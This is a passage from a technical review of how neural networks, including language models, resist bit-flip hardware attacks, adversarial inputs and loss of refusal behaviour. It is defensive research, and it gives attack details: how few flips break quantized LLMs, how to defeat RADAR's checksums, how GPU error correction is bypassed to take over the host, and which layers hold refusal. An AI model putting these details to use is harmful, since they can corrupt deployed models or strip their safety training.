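In all these experiments, the attacker could still succeed after one component was protected. The protection was useless, leaving success as easy and as likely as before, only against an attacker who can flip any bit and needs just one. Guo and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker in the exclusion experiment. In that case, their warning that protecting one part may not substantially improve robustness is, if anything, too mild. The results don't show that the same protection would fail against an attacker who has only a few flippable bits to choose from, or one who needs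 many flips and wants to avoid being noticed.

The distinction matters in practice because a defender can combine an insufficient protection with other measures. *DNN-Defender* measures security by the time an attacker needs to break the system, which it estimates at about 1,180 days for one type of memory. Yan and colleagues recommend regularly checking the stored weights for changes. Suppose an attacker can manage five flips a day, and the operator checks the weights every night and reloads a clean copy if any have changed. The 3-flip attack on the INT8 version of Qwen3-8B would succeed on the first day. With the output head protected, the 17-flip attack would take more than three days, so the nightly reload would undo it before it was complete. The nightly check would not stop a one-flip attack from doing damage for the rest of the day.

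## Can a model be changed so that no component is decisive?

A defender who protects components one at a time always has to look for the next weak one. The defender can instead change how the whole model stores its weights, so that no single weight matters very much. Many of the most dangerous weights are dangerous because their inputs are activation outliers, so spreading each outlier over many channels should make those weights safer.

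### How a rotation spreads an outlier

*Rotated Robustness* does this without retraining the model. It first maps sensitivity by channel rather than by component. The researchers run 128 passages of ordinary text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model and record the largest absolute value that each input channel of each attention and MLP matrix receives.

Next they mix the channels that have high peaks with other channels. One mixing step takes the values a and b from two channels and replaces them with

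(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

Mixing an outlier of 6 with a channel at 0 turns the pair (6, 0) into about (4.24, 4.24). Mixing each of those with another channel at 0 gives four values of 3. Each further round doubles the number of channels and divides the values by √2, so after eight rounds in total the outlier has become 256 values of 0.375. Channels with higher peaks get more rounds.

Mixing keeps the sum of the squares the same (6² is 36, and so is 4.24² + 4.24², apart from rounding). Mathematicians call an operation like this orthogonal, and the paper describes it as a rotation. It is easy to reverse, so the last step is to apply the inverse rotation to the weights. If X is the input, W the weights, Q the rotation and Qᵀ its inverse, then

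XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

For example, suppose the two channels feed weights of 0.5 and 0.2. The original output is 6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 = 3. After rotation, the weights are 0.495 and 0.212, and the output is still 4.24 × 0.495 + 4.24 × 0.212 = 3. The researchers calculate the rotated weights once, convert them to INT8 and store them in place of the originals. The only extra step while the model runs is mixing the inputs.

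In the original matrix, a flip that adds 0.5 to the first weight changes the output by 3. After one round of mixing, the same error changes the output by 2.12, and after eight rounds it changes the output by 0.19.

However, the rotation makes other weights more sensitive. An error of 0.5 in the second weight used to have no effect because its input was 0, but after one round of rotation it also changes the output by 2.12. The average squared change across the two weights is 4.5 both before and after, so the rotation evens out the effect of errors without reducing it on average. This still helps a great deal, because a model can tolerate many small errors but one huge error may break it.

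The rotation can occasionally create a peak. If both channels hold 6 for the same token, the rotation turns (6, 6) into (8.49, 0). The researchers therefore guarantee only that the rotation spreads out each channel's own contribution, and use experiments to check whether that is enough.

The rotated model computes the same function as the original and its components keep their roles, so deleting an important down-projection would do as much harm as before. Only the individual weights inside the matrix become less decisive. Spreading a behaviour such as refusal over more neurons would instead change how the model produces that behaviour.

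### Tests with random and chosen flips

The first test injected random faults into four models stored in INT8, with 1,000 trials per model. Each bit in the attention and MLP matrices had a 0.03% chance of flipping, or about 860,000 flips per trial in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 15.7 million in the largest, Qwen2.5-7B. A trial counted as a failure if perplexity rose above 100.

Without protection, Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 trials, and the other three models failed one or two each. With the rotation, none of the four models failed a trial. Qwen2.5-7B's worst perplexity fell from about 32,500 to 8.43.

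The absence of failures in the other three models is weak evidence by itself, because a model that fails in 0.1% of trials would have no failures in about 37% of 1,000-trial experiments. The worst perplexities of these three models are better evidence. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the worst trial reached a perplexity of 934 without protection and 6.36 with it.

The second test used the progressive search, which adds one damaging flip at a time. The researchers ran it on eight models, up to 100 flips each, and repeated the search for each protected version. The unprotected models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, six models stayed below 100 throughout, and the other two exceeded it at 79 flips (OPT-125M) and 99 flips (Qwen2.5-0.5B). After 100 flips, the rotated Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.5% of 400 exam questions correctly, close to its normal score.

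This result is much better than the one from protecting a single matrix, but a better search might do more damage. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B, the evolutionary search found far more ruinous single flips than the progressive search. These tests don't show whether the rotation would hold up as well against the evolutionary search.

### Three other defences

The same tests covered three older methods. *Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Mohammadi Makrani and colleagues, 2024) proposed FaR, which repurposes some unimportant connections to share the work of important ones. FaR prevented all failures in the random trials. Against the progressive search, it raised the number of flips needed in six of the eight models, but every model still exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 46 flips.

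*RADAR* (2021) divides the weights into groups and stores a two-bit checksum for each. If a checksum changes, the defence suppresses the whole group, because it has no copy of the original weights. After an attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier, this raised accuracy from 0.18% to above 60%.

In the random trials on language models, RADAR failed every time. Each group had 512 weights, or 4,096 bits, so the chance of at least one flip in a group was 1 − 0.9997^4,096, or about 71%. A defence that suppresses every damaged group would therefore remove most of the model. At this fault rate, the defence does more harm than the flips, but soft errors are normally far rarer. The progressive search is a fairer test because it makes at most 100 flips, and all eight models protected by RADAR exceeded a perplexity of 100 within that limit.

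Ashkboos and colleagues developed the third method, QuaRot, in 2024 to run language models in 4-bit formats, which represent outliers poorly. They did not design it as a defence. It also rotates the inputs and weights, but mixes all the channels thoroughly without checking which ones have high peaks. In the random trials, its results were almost identical to those of the selective rotation in *Rotated Robustness*.

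### Recreating a known fault

The researchers also considered an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. For each of the three single-bit flips they had traced in OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, they counted how many stored bits the attacker would have to change to cause the same error in a protected model.

An attacker needed between one and six changes against FaR. RADAR took two, because a second change in the same group can cancel the first in the checksum. For example, if one change adds 64 to the group's total, another that subtracts 64 restores it. The selective rotation took between 1,906 and 12,197 changes, because an error in one original weight corresponds to small errors in hundreds or thousands of rotated ones.

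These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, along with the time each defence adds:

| Defence | Random trials failed, out of 1,000 | Bits needed to recreate the fault | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 1 | none | none |
| FaR | 0 | 6 | 434% | 118% |
| RADAR | 1,000 | 2 | 4% | 123% |
| QuaRot (full rotation) | 0 | 12,341 | 23% | 6% |
| Selective rotation | 0 | 6,133 | 6% | 5% |

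The thousands of bits in the third column make the rotations look safer than they are, because an attacker does not need to recreate one particular fault and can look for a way to do similar damage with fewer changes. In OPT-125M, recreating the traced fault took 1,906 changes, but 79 changes found by the progressive search were enough to push perplexity past 100. The comparison is not exact, because the recreated fault raised perplexity much further, to about 2,870. The researchers warn that other attacks may need fewer changes than these counts.

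The time figures for FaR and RADAR come from new versions that the researchers wrote for an NVIDIA H200 GPU, and better software might be faster. *FaRAccel* (Nazari, Saber Latibari and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that FaR adds noticeable time and memory use and proposes special hardware to speed it up.

The original RADAR paper reported less than 2% extra time on ResNet-18, and reading a prompt on the H200 took only 4% longer. The overhead is larger when generating text, because the computer spends most of its time reading nearly all the weights from memory for every token, and a software checksum reads them again. When the model reads a long prompt, it uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so one extra reading adds little time. Huang and colleagues give the same reason for applying checksums to only some matrices.

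### Whether the rotation needs a sensitivity map

QuaRot uses no sensitivity map, yet it matched the selective rotation on five of the eight models, all with at least a billion weights. Neither version of those five passed perplexity 100 within 100 flips. The selective rotation did better on the three smaller models, raising the number of flips needed from 40 to 79 in OPT-125M, from 80 to 99 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 43 to more than 100 in SmolLM2-360M. The two methods might also differ on the larger models if the search continued beyond 100 flips.

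In a further experiment, the researchers kept the amount of mixing the same but chose at random, rather than with the map, which channels got the most. After 100 flips, perplexity in Llama-2-7B was about 181,000 with the random choice and 5.31 with the map. The map did better in all 12 combinations of model and setting they tried.

The two results are compatible. A defender who mixes every channel thoroughly does not need to know where the outliers are, but one who mixes some channels less to save time does, because choosing the wrong channels leaves an outlier almost intact. For large models, knowing where the outliers are therefore seems to improve the defence's speed more than its strength. The time saved is mainly in reading prompts, where the selective rotation added 5% to 14% to the time in four models and QuaRot added 14% to 68%. During text generation, the selective rotation added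 0.5% to 10% and QuaRot added 4% to 15%. The storage needed for either was less than 0.6% of the model's size.

Unlike in targeted hardening, the defender rotates every attention and MLP matrix and uses the map only to decide how much to mix each channel, so no matrix is left unprotected. An error in the map would still weaken the defence, as the random choice shows.

### Parts of the model outside the rotation

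In all these tests, bits could flip only in the INT8 weights of the attention and MLP matrices. The tests excluded the embeddings (which turn tokens into lists of numbers), the normalisation layers, the scale factors and the rotation's own data. They also appear to have excluded the output head. The random trials on Llama-2-7B averaged 15.54 million flips, which at a rate of 0.03% of bits implies about 6.48 billion eight-bit weights, the size of the model's 32 layers without the head.

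These gaps matter because attackers already know of weak points there. Yan and colleagues attacked a single row of the output head, and the critical bits that Guo and colleagues found in the INT8 version of Gemma-3-12B were all in small BF16 components such as normalisation layers. Rotating the INT8 matrices would leave those bits as harmful as before, because a rotated matrix responds to a corrupted input exactly as the original does.

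The rotation is difficult to extend to normalisation layers because they multiply each channel by its own weight. After the rotation, each channel is a blend of several original ones, so no single weight is right for it. *Rotated Robustness* leaves these layers to some other form of protection.

Attacking the scale factors bypasses the defence even more directly. In these tests, each output channel of an INT8 matrix had its own scale factor. One bit flip in the exponent can change a scale factor from 0.01 to 0.16, which makes every weight for that channel 16 times too large. The channel's output is then also 16 times too large, however thoroughly the defender has mixed the inputs. *Rotated Robustness* cites Flip-S, a 2025 attack on vision transformers that exploits this weakness.

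Instead of relying on the rotation to protect the scale factors, a defender could easily keep several copies of them. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 INT8 weights takes up about 16.8 megabytes, and its 4,096 scale factors take up 16 kilobytes, or 0.1% as much. The normalisation weights and the rotation's own data are also small enough to copy easily. Targeted hardening makes good sense for these parts because they are very small and known in advance. The output head is the exception because it is a large matrix, and the rotation would have to cover it too.

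The number format also limits how much rotation can help. With 4,096 channels, a rotation can reduce an outlier by a factor of at most 64 (the square root of 4,096). That is useful in INT8, but in BF16 one bit flip can multiply a weight by 2^128, so dividing the effect by 64 would hardly help.

A simple range limit could deal with such enormous values. Yan and colleagues tested one that forces every weight back into its layer's original range while the model runs. It had almost no effect on their attack in two of three models. In the third, it lowered the share of replies that reached the length limit only from 99% to 79%. Most of the damage evidently came from changes small enough to stay within the normal range.

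Some attacks don't change the weights. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied models compiled into stand-alone programs and found that existing defences against bit flips could not protect them, because the program itself gives attackers new targets.

### Checking or protecting all the weights

A defender can try to detect any change to the weights instead of making each flip less harmful. This also needs no sensitivity map. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed test text of about 200 tokens through the model after each user's prompt, before releasing the reply. It compares the model's final list of scores with a stored copy, and any difference means something has changed.

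This check detected more than 94% of random single flips and nearly all cases with several flips, and increased running time by about 1% to 7.7%. When it detects a change, the system locates the wrong weights and restores up to 50 per layer, using spare data that takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory. Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this repair is over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

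The check covers parts that the rotation leaves out. A flip in a normalisation layer, a scale factor or the output-head row for the token that ends a reply would change the scores for the test text. The 6% of single flips it misses are probably mostly harmless, because a flip that ruins the model's output generally would almost certainly change the test output too. However, the check would miss a flip in the embedding of a word that does not appear in the test text. An attacker who knew the text could look for such gaps, so a defender should keep it secret and change it often.

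*SANAI* (2026) stores the check inside the weights. In each block of 16 INT8 weights, it replaces the last bit of 14 weights with check bits calculated from the other seven bits of all 16. This changes a weight by at most one step, which is rarely noticeable, and uses no extra memory. The check also depends on a key, which should make it harder for an attacker to cancel one bit flip with another, as the attack on RADAR did. The check needs its own circuit on the chip, so it suits chip designers more than people who run models on existing GPUs.

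Designers could also protect the most important bits of every weight. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) examined FP16 models for text, speech and images, and concluded that the lowest 6 of the 16 bits could safely be left unprotected in all of them. When 1% of values had faults, flips in the low fraction bits only moderately damaged an image generator's pictures, while flips in the sign and exponent bits ruined them.

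This study tested random faults, but protecting the top ten bits of each FP16 weight would also limit an attacker. If those bits were truly safe, flipping all six of the remaining bits would change an ordinary value by at most 63/1,024, or about 6%. This limit would apply throughout the model, whereas protecting a single component leaves the attacker free to make large changes elsewhere. However, the memory would have to protect 10 out of every 16 bits in the model.

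### Error correction in GPU memory

Error correction covers everything in the GPU's memory, including the scale factors and normalisation layers. On workstation GPUs it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%, which is enough to deter some operators. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rent out such GPUs with error correction switched off by default.

Error correction also no longer stops Rowhammer completely. On these GPUs, it can repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but it may mistake three for a single error and change the wrong bit. Lin and colleagues switched correction off, searched four banks of memory on each of four GPU models, and found 387 places where two bits flipped in the same block and two places where three did. They then switched correction on in an RTX A6000 and recorded 94 errors that it detected but could not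 repair, and one that it missed.

Error correction is still a serious obstacle for an attacker who wants to change a model's weights unnoticed. Nearly all flips are single, and the memory repairs them. A double flip shuts down the GPU, so the model stops instead of running with a bad weight. Only a triple flip goes undetected, and the attacker would need one that fell on useful bits. Crashing the GPU is much easier. The A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour during the attack, and each one required a reset.

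*RangeGuard*, which uses the same spare bytes to keep values within their expected ranges, could protect weights better. It can correct two out-of-range values in each 32-byte block, so it should handle most double flips. The paper reports negligible slowdown and no extra storage. But the method restores values only approximately, which is enough for weights but not for memory addresses.

Memory addresses are the more serious problem. Lin and colleagues used uncorrected errors to corrupt the GPU's record of where data is stored, which gave them full control of the host computer even with error correction switched on. An attacker with that control can overwrite the model, regardless of which weights are sensitive or how evenly a rotation has spread the risk.

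According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with isolation that limits which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. This should block or greatly limit the takeover, although Lin and colleagues achieved it once with the isolation active, using the one error that the correction missed. They also suggest monitoring the count of corrected errors, which rises sharply during an attack. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so administrators would need to check it often.

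The confirmed cases are all workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the GPUs they tested with HBM, the type of memory in most data-centre GPUs, or in their earlier tests on an A100 with HBM. Later attacks may still succeed on HBM, since Yan and colleagues cite a 2024 study as evidence that Rowhammer can work on it. For the GPUs already affected, The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the researchers see no complete fix without new hardware.

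## Do adversarial inputs exploit particular layers, and does retraining those layers help?

Adversarial inputs, whether text or slightly altered images, don't change the model's weights or hardware, so checksums and error correction don't protect against them.

The weak point is also harder to locate than with a flipped bit, which has a definite address, because an adversarial input passes through every layer. If a layer responds very differently to the original and altered inputs, it may have amplified a small difference, or the difference may already have been large when it reached that layer.

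### Causing a difference and passing it on

Suppose an altered image creates a difference of size 1 at the input of a 12-layer model, and every layer makes the difference 1.5 times as large. The difference is 1.5 after the first layer and about 130 after the last. Because all the layers amplify equally, retraining any one of them to stop amplifying the difference would cut the final value by a third, to about 86. A map of the differences would still make the last layer look by far the worst, since it adds about 43 while the first adds only 0.5.

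Comparing a model's activations on normal and altered inputs shows where the difference is large, but not which layer caused the difference. To find the cause, researchers have to change a layer and see whether the model becomes more robust. Even this test can mislead, because removing the difference at layer 0 protects the model whether or not layer 0 amplifies it.

The standard way to make a model more robust is adversarial training. At each step, developers search for the small disturbance δ that raises the loss most, then train the model to give the right answer despite it. They choose the weights that minimise

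average over examples of [largest loss on x + δ, with δ no larger than ε]

where x is the normal input and ε is the limit on the disturbance. Developers normally update all the weights. Selective versions either update only some of them or apply the disturbance at a chosen layer inside the model.

### Early layers in image classifiers

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided VGG and ResNet image classifiers into six modules each, reset some modules to random weights, and retrained only those modules on adversarial images.

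Retraining only the late modules did not make the networks robust, but retraining only the early ones helped a great deal. Conversely, retraining just the first two modules of robust networks on normal images removed the robustness, while accuracy on normal images hardly changed.

Their explanation is that the early layers of an ordinary network turn adversarial images into internal values that normal images never produce. In a ResNet-50, the values for the two kinds of image already differed clearly after the first block of layers and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Later layers cannot classify such values consistently, so retraining only those layers does not fix the problem.

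However, several layers were responsible. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, the first layer brought the largest gain, but gains accumulated over about seven layers. On ImageNet, which has larger images and many more categories, the middle modules also mattered.

### Module robust criticality

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, started from networks that had already had adversarial training and looked for parts that could change without harm. They call their measure module robust criticality, and a module here is a single layer. If θ stands for the network's weights and R(θ) for its average loss under the worst small change to each image, then

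criticality of module i = largest possible R(θ + Δ) − R(θ)

where Δ changes only the weights of module i, by at most 10% of their overall size. For example, if the loss is 1.5 and the worst permitted change to a module raises it to 1.6, the module's criticality is 0.1.

Retraining within the 10% limit can't raise the loss by more than the score, so a low score guarantees that it will do little harm. A high score doesn't prove that retraining would do harm, because training might never move the weights in the worst direction. The guarantee is weaker in practice because Zhu and colleagues save time by generating the adversarial images only once, before they change the weights, and a fresh attack on the changed network could do more damage.

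They use the score for almost the opposite of targeted hardening. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on normal images, so they retrain the least critical module on normal images to recover some of that accuracy, and then blend the old and new weights. This raised accuracy by about 1.5% without reducing robustness. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) later used a very similar score to choose which layers of an image encoder to fine-tune.

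In a ResNet-18, the least critical module was in the second of the network's four stages, and retraining a module in the last stage gave the worst trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This need not conflict with the importance of early layers, because Siddiqui and Breuel looked for layers that must be retrained to gain robustness, while Zhu and colleagues looked for layers that can be retrained without losing it.

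### Maps that change with training

Which layers matter also depends on the training method. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on the same data with different methods. They defined criticality more simply, as how much the output probabilities change when random numbers replace one layer's weights. One layer in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but 95% in a network trained with PixMix, which alters the training images.

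Adversarial training raised the average criticality, and stronger attacks during training raised it further. Most of the increase was in the first two stages, and the last stage hardly changed. This fits Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that robust and ordinary networks differ most in their early layers. These changes are another reason to redo a sensitivity map after retraining. Adversarial training might also make selective protection against hardware faults less effective, because it leaves the network with fewer layers it can do without. That inference is uncertain, though, because replacing a whole layer with random numbers is a much cruder disturbance than a bit flip.

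Which layers are most vulnerable can change during a single training run. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) studied a fast form of adversarial training that sometimes breaks down suddenly, leaving the model with little robustness. Before the breakdown, random changes to the weights did less harm in early layers than in late ones. Once the breakdown began, the early layers became the most distorted.

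### Where the difference grows in transformers

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) tracks 500 adversarial images through a 12-layer vision transformer. In layers 0 to 2, the model's internal representation of each adversarial image stayed very close to that of the original image. The two representations drifted apart in layers 3 to 8 and diverged sharply in layers 9 to 11.

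They also compared which neurons mattered most for each version of the image. Few neurons in layers 0 to 2 were important only for the adversarial version. In the late layers, such neurons made up 60% to 70% of the top 2% of neurons by importance, but their share dropped sharply at the very end. The effect spread earlier and further in the MLPs than in attention.

The 12-layer example would produce this pattern even if the late layers were no worse than the others. So Islam and colleagues turned down the neurons that mattered only for adversarial images. Doing this in layer 0 alone restored much of the accuracy, while doing it only in the last few layers restored almost none. In their main test, the defence raised accuracy on adversarial images from 0% to 71.6% and lowered accuracy on normal images from 88.0% to 85.7%.

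This is good evidence that a defender should intervene early, but poor evidence that layer 0 causes the problem, since everything the later layers receive passes through layer 0. The defence may also have worked partly because the attack is fragile. Attackers tune such images closely to one version of a model, so almost any change to the early processing may stop the images from working. Adding random noise to the images, which targets no layer, raised accuracy against the same attack from 0% to 45.8%. Islam and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the defence and could search for new images with the neurons already turned down.

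Models that combine vision and language seem most sensitive in their middle layers. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines the vision encoder, which converts an image into a form the language model can read. Attention in this encoder calculates how much each image patch should draw on the others, then passes on content in those proportions. The value vectors carry that content.

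The researchers looked for small image changes that disturbed one kind of internal value as much as possible, in a chosen group of layers. The table shows how often the disturbance led to a wrong answer when they aimed at the value vectors:

| Layers targeted | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65.5% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| Middle | 93.6% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Late | 36.2% | 66.4% | 91.6% |
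| All | 21.8% | 40.5% | 88.9% |

The middle layers are the most sensitive in all three models, though in Qwen2.5-VL the early and late layers are nearly as sensitive.

Attacks aimed at all the layers worked least well, even though those layers include the middle ones. An attacker who can disturb any layer can't really be weaker than one who is restricted to a few, so the figures partly measure how well each target guides the search. The attacker's change also enters through the image, so the early layers must pass it on before the middle layers can respond. Hardening the early layers might therefore protect the middle ones.

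### Volatile layers and informative layers

A layer's score can also mislead when the measure takes the model's errors into account. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, define the volatility of layer k by comparing pairs of inputs:

volatility at layer k = average of (difference in loss ÷ distance between the inputs at layer k)

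If the losses on two film reviews differ by 0.6, and the reviews are 2 units apart at layer 3 and 12 units apart at layer 10, the pair contributes 0.6/2 = 0.3 to the volatility of layer 3 and 0.6/12 = 0.05 to that of layer 10. High volatility means that the layer places inputs close together even though the model has a much higher loss on one than on the other.

Sun and colleagues measured volatility in seven language models and attacked each model by replacing words with near-synonyms. Late layers mostly had low volatility, yet their volatility best predicted how often the attack succeeded. A defender who hardened only the most volatile layers would therefore have overlooked these late layers.

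The formula helps explain this because the difference in loss is the same at every layer, so within one model the score only reflects how far apart each layer places the inputs. Late layers may score low because they spread inputs widely, while differences between models at that depth are still related to robustness. But the evidence comes from only seven models. Average volatility across all layers explained 35% of the variation in attack success, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance about one time in six with seven unrelated pairs of numbers.

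Sun and colleagues also used these results in training. At each step they picked a layer at random, favouring those that were volatile or informative, and added its volatility to the loss. The accuracy of BERT, an older language model, on attacked film reviews rose from 47.9% to 75.1%, compared with 69.2% after training on attacked reviews. This suggests that these results were useful, but the training also changed other layers, so it doesn't show that hardening the chosen layers alone would be enough.

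### Training against a disturbance at one point

The clearest evidence that the most sensitive point can be the wrong one to harden comes from a small transformer that compresses sentences for radio transmission and reconstructs them at the other end. Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Defend?*, disturbed this model either at the embeddings, where the text enters, or at the output of the encoder, three layers later. They also trained separate versions to resist a disturbance at each point. The table gives approximate scores for the reconstructed text, where 1 is perfect:

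| Point of the attack | No defence | Trained at the embeddings | Trained at the encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Encoder output | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

A sensitivity map of the undefended model would show the encoder output as the weak point. Training the model there would raise its score under attack at that point from 0.10 to 0.64, but lower its score under attack at the embeddings from 0.71 to 0.27. Adversarial text enters through the embeddings, whereas attacking the encoder output requires access to the inside of the transmitting device, so this training would probably make the model more vulnerable to the more likely attack.

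Training at the embeddings helped against both attacks, and it protected against the attack at the encoder output better than training at the encoder output did. This is probably because a disturbance at the embeddings passes through the encoder, so all the later layers are trained to handle it. Training at the encoder output never exposes the earlier layers to a disturbance. It also lowered the score on undisturbed text by about 0.26, compared with 0.09 for training at the embeddings.

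The map correctly showed where a disturbance does most damage. Slim and colleagues could predict the most sensitive points from the gradients on normal text, before running any attack. But these turned out not to be the points where training helps most.

Training at both points kept most of the benefit at the encoder output and avoided much of the harm at the embeddings. But when the researchers adapted the model to classify reviews as positive or negative, training at either point or both made it give every review the same answer. The model is very small and the disturbance was large, so bigger models may behave differently.

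*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applied disturbances inside a much larger model, Qwen3-8B, during training. Among single locations, the middle layers (8 to 16) gave the largest drop in successful attacks, while the embeddings and final layers were much less effective. However, disturbing five points spread through the model reached the same level of protection in fewer steps than any single layer.

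### Retraining a small share of the weights

Defenders can also apply the disturbance at the input as usual but update only some of the weights. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested this on three vision transformers. They ran one round of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients, then retrained only those. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

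| Model | Weights retrained | Accuracy on adversarial images, selective / full | Accuracy on normal images, selective / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 3.6% | 44.4% / 43.6% | 82.6% / 85.0% |
| ViT-S | 3.7% | 41.5% / 42.6% | 78.1% / 83.1% |
| Swin-B | 4.8% | 37.1% / 39.0% | 67.4% / 72.0% |

Retraining under 5% of the weights gives nearly the same robustness as retraining them all. The small lead in ViT-B could easily be due to chance, and all three models lose some accuracy on normal images with selective training. With either method, every model still misclassifies more than half of the adversarial images.

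The choice of weights matters. In ViT-B, retraining a random 5% of the weights gave only 11.9% accuracy on adversarial images, and choosing the weights with the largest gradients on normal images instead gave 25.4%. However, those two models also scored only 52% and 54% on normal images, so they had trained badly in general, not only in robustness.

This is the best result for selective adversarial training so far, but it doesn't support hardening only a few layers, because Wang and colleagues chose individual weights from the attention and MLP matrices throughout the model. The result also doesn't show that the original weakness lay in those weights, because training can change one set of weights to compensate for a problem elsewhere.

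The selected weights affected accuracy on normal images as well as robustness. In a fully retrained ViT-B, setting the 5% of weights with the largest gradients to zero cut accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7% on adversarial images and from 85.0% to 29.8% on normal images. The selection also went out of date quickly. By the tenth of 40 rounds of training, a new search would have selected only about 56% of the same weights.

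Selective training used about 15% less peak memory than full training but took almost exactly as long, because the computer still had to calculate all the gradients. For a company with the resources for full training, the loss of accuracy on normal images may well outweigh the memory saving.

*Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025) suggests that updating a single layer is not enough. In its tests on a transformer that removes haze from photographs, retraining a larger part of the model worked better and was still fast, though the images produced under attack were slightly worse than with a slower method that retrained more.

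A model's structure sometimes shows which part to retrain, without a sensitivity map. CLIP, which matches images to captions, has separate encoders for images and text. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that adversarial training of the image encoder alone worked significantly better than also retraining the text encoder or the whole model. The adversarial images enter only the image encoder, so changing the text encoder probably just distorts caption encodings that were already correct.

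Even retraining that works may protect only against the kind of disturbance used in training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) examined models trained on blurred and otherwise degraded images. These models tended to reach the right answer at an earlier layer than the original model, but the improvement did not carry over to other kinds of disturbance.

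## Is refusal of harmful requests held in a few components, and does reinforcing them help?

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned to write. This leaves two versions of the model, one that refuses and one that mostly answers. Researchers can copy parts of the first into the second to see which parts make it refuse.

### Copying refusal into another model

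Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models in *Localizing Safety Alignment*. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers, and RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. The second is Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and a safety-trained version of it. The researchers kept only requests that the safety-trained model refused and the original model answered, up to 30 from each of three benchmarks. The table shows the number of refusals out of 30 after copying.

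| Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based pair, all MLPs | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Qwen-based pair, all attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama pair, all MLPs | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Llama pair, all attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The MLPs restored more refusals than attention in every case, but they also hold about seven times as many weights in the Qwen-based model and about four times as many in the Llama model. When Zong and colleagues repeated the test with 100 new requests on the Qwen-based pair, the MLPs restored 61 refusals and attention restored 8, a ratio of about 7.6, so refusals per weight were roughly equal. Most of the refusal behaviour depends on the MLPs, but these results don't show that it is concentrated there.

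The MLPs do not hold all of the refusal behaviour either. On SGXSTest, the safety-trained Llama model refused all 30 requests, while the hybrid with its MLP weights refused 4 and the hybrid with its attention weights refused none. Most of the 30 refusals must need both sets of weights together, or parts that neither experiment copied, such as the output head.

Copying the MLPs also made the model refuse some harmless requests. In the larger test, the researchers selected 100 harmless requests that the safety-trained model had refused. The hybrid with copied MLPs refused 33 of them, and the one with copied attention refused 2.

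Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers to find which depth matters most. They started with the block that restored the most refusals by itself, then repeatedly added the remaining block that helped most. They ran this search for each combination of pair and benchmark, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network.

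The six-out-of-six result is weaker support for this than it appears. In both SGXSTest searches, layers 8 to 11 won only on a tie-break that counted other safe answers. Five of the seven blocks in the Qwen-based model had restored three refusals each, and no block in the Llama model had restored any. In the larger test, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals out of 100 and layers 20 to 23 restored 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

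Copying whole layers, with both attention and MLP weights, restored more refusals when the layers came from the second half of the Qwen-based model (44 of 100) than from the first half (24), even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11. Copying five layers restored 8, whether they came from the start, the middle or the end of the model. Layers 8 to 11 may well be the best single block, but most of the refusal behaviour depends on weights elsewhere.

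### Why a simple ranking fails

A defender who tests each block alone and reinforces those with the highest scores could miss blocks that help only in combination with others. In the Llama results on TwinPrompt, copying the eight blocks one at a time restored three refusals in total, while copying them together restored 21. Layers 20 to 23 restored none alone and came last in the search, but adding them to the other seven blocks raised the number of refusals from 12 to 21.

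A threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose a model refuses when the signals from its blocks add up to at least 6, and blocks A, B and C contribute 3, 3 and 1. Copying any one block into an unaligned model doesn't produce refusal, so all three score zero, but copying A and B together does.

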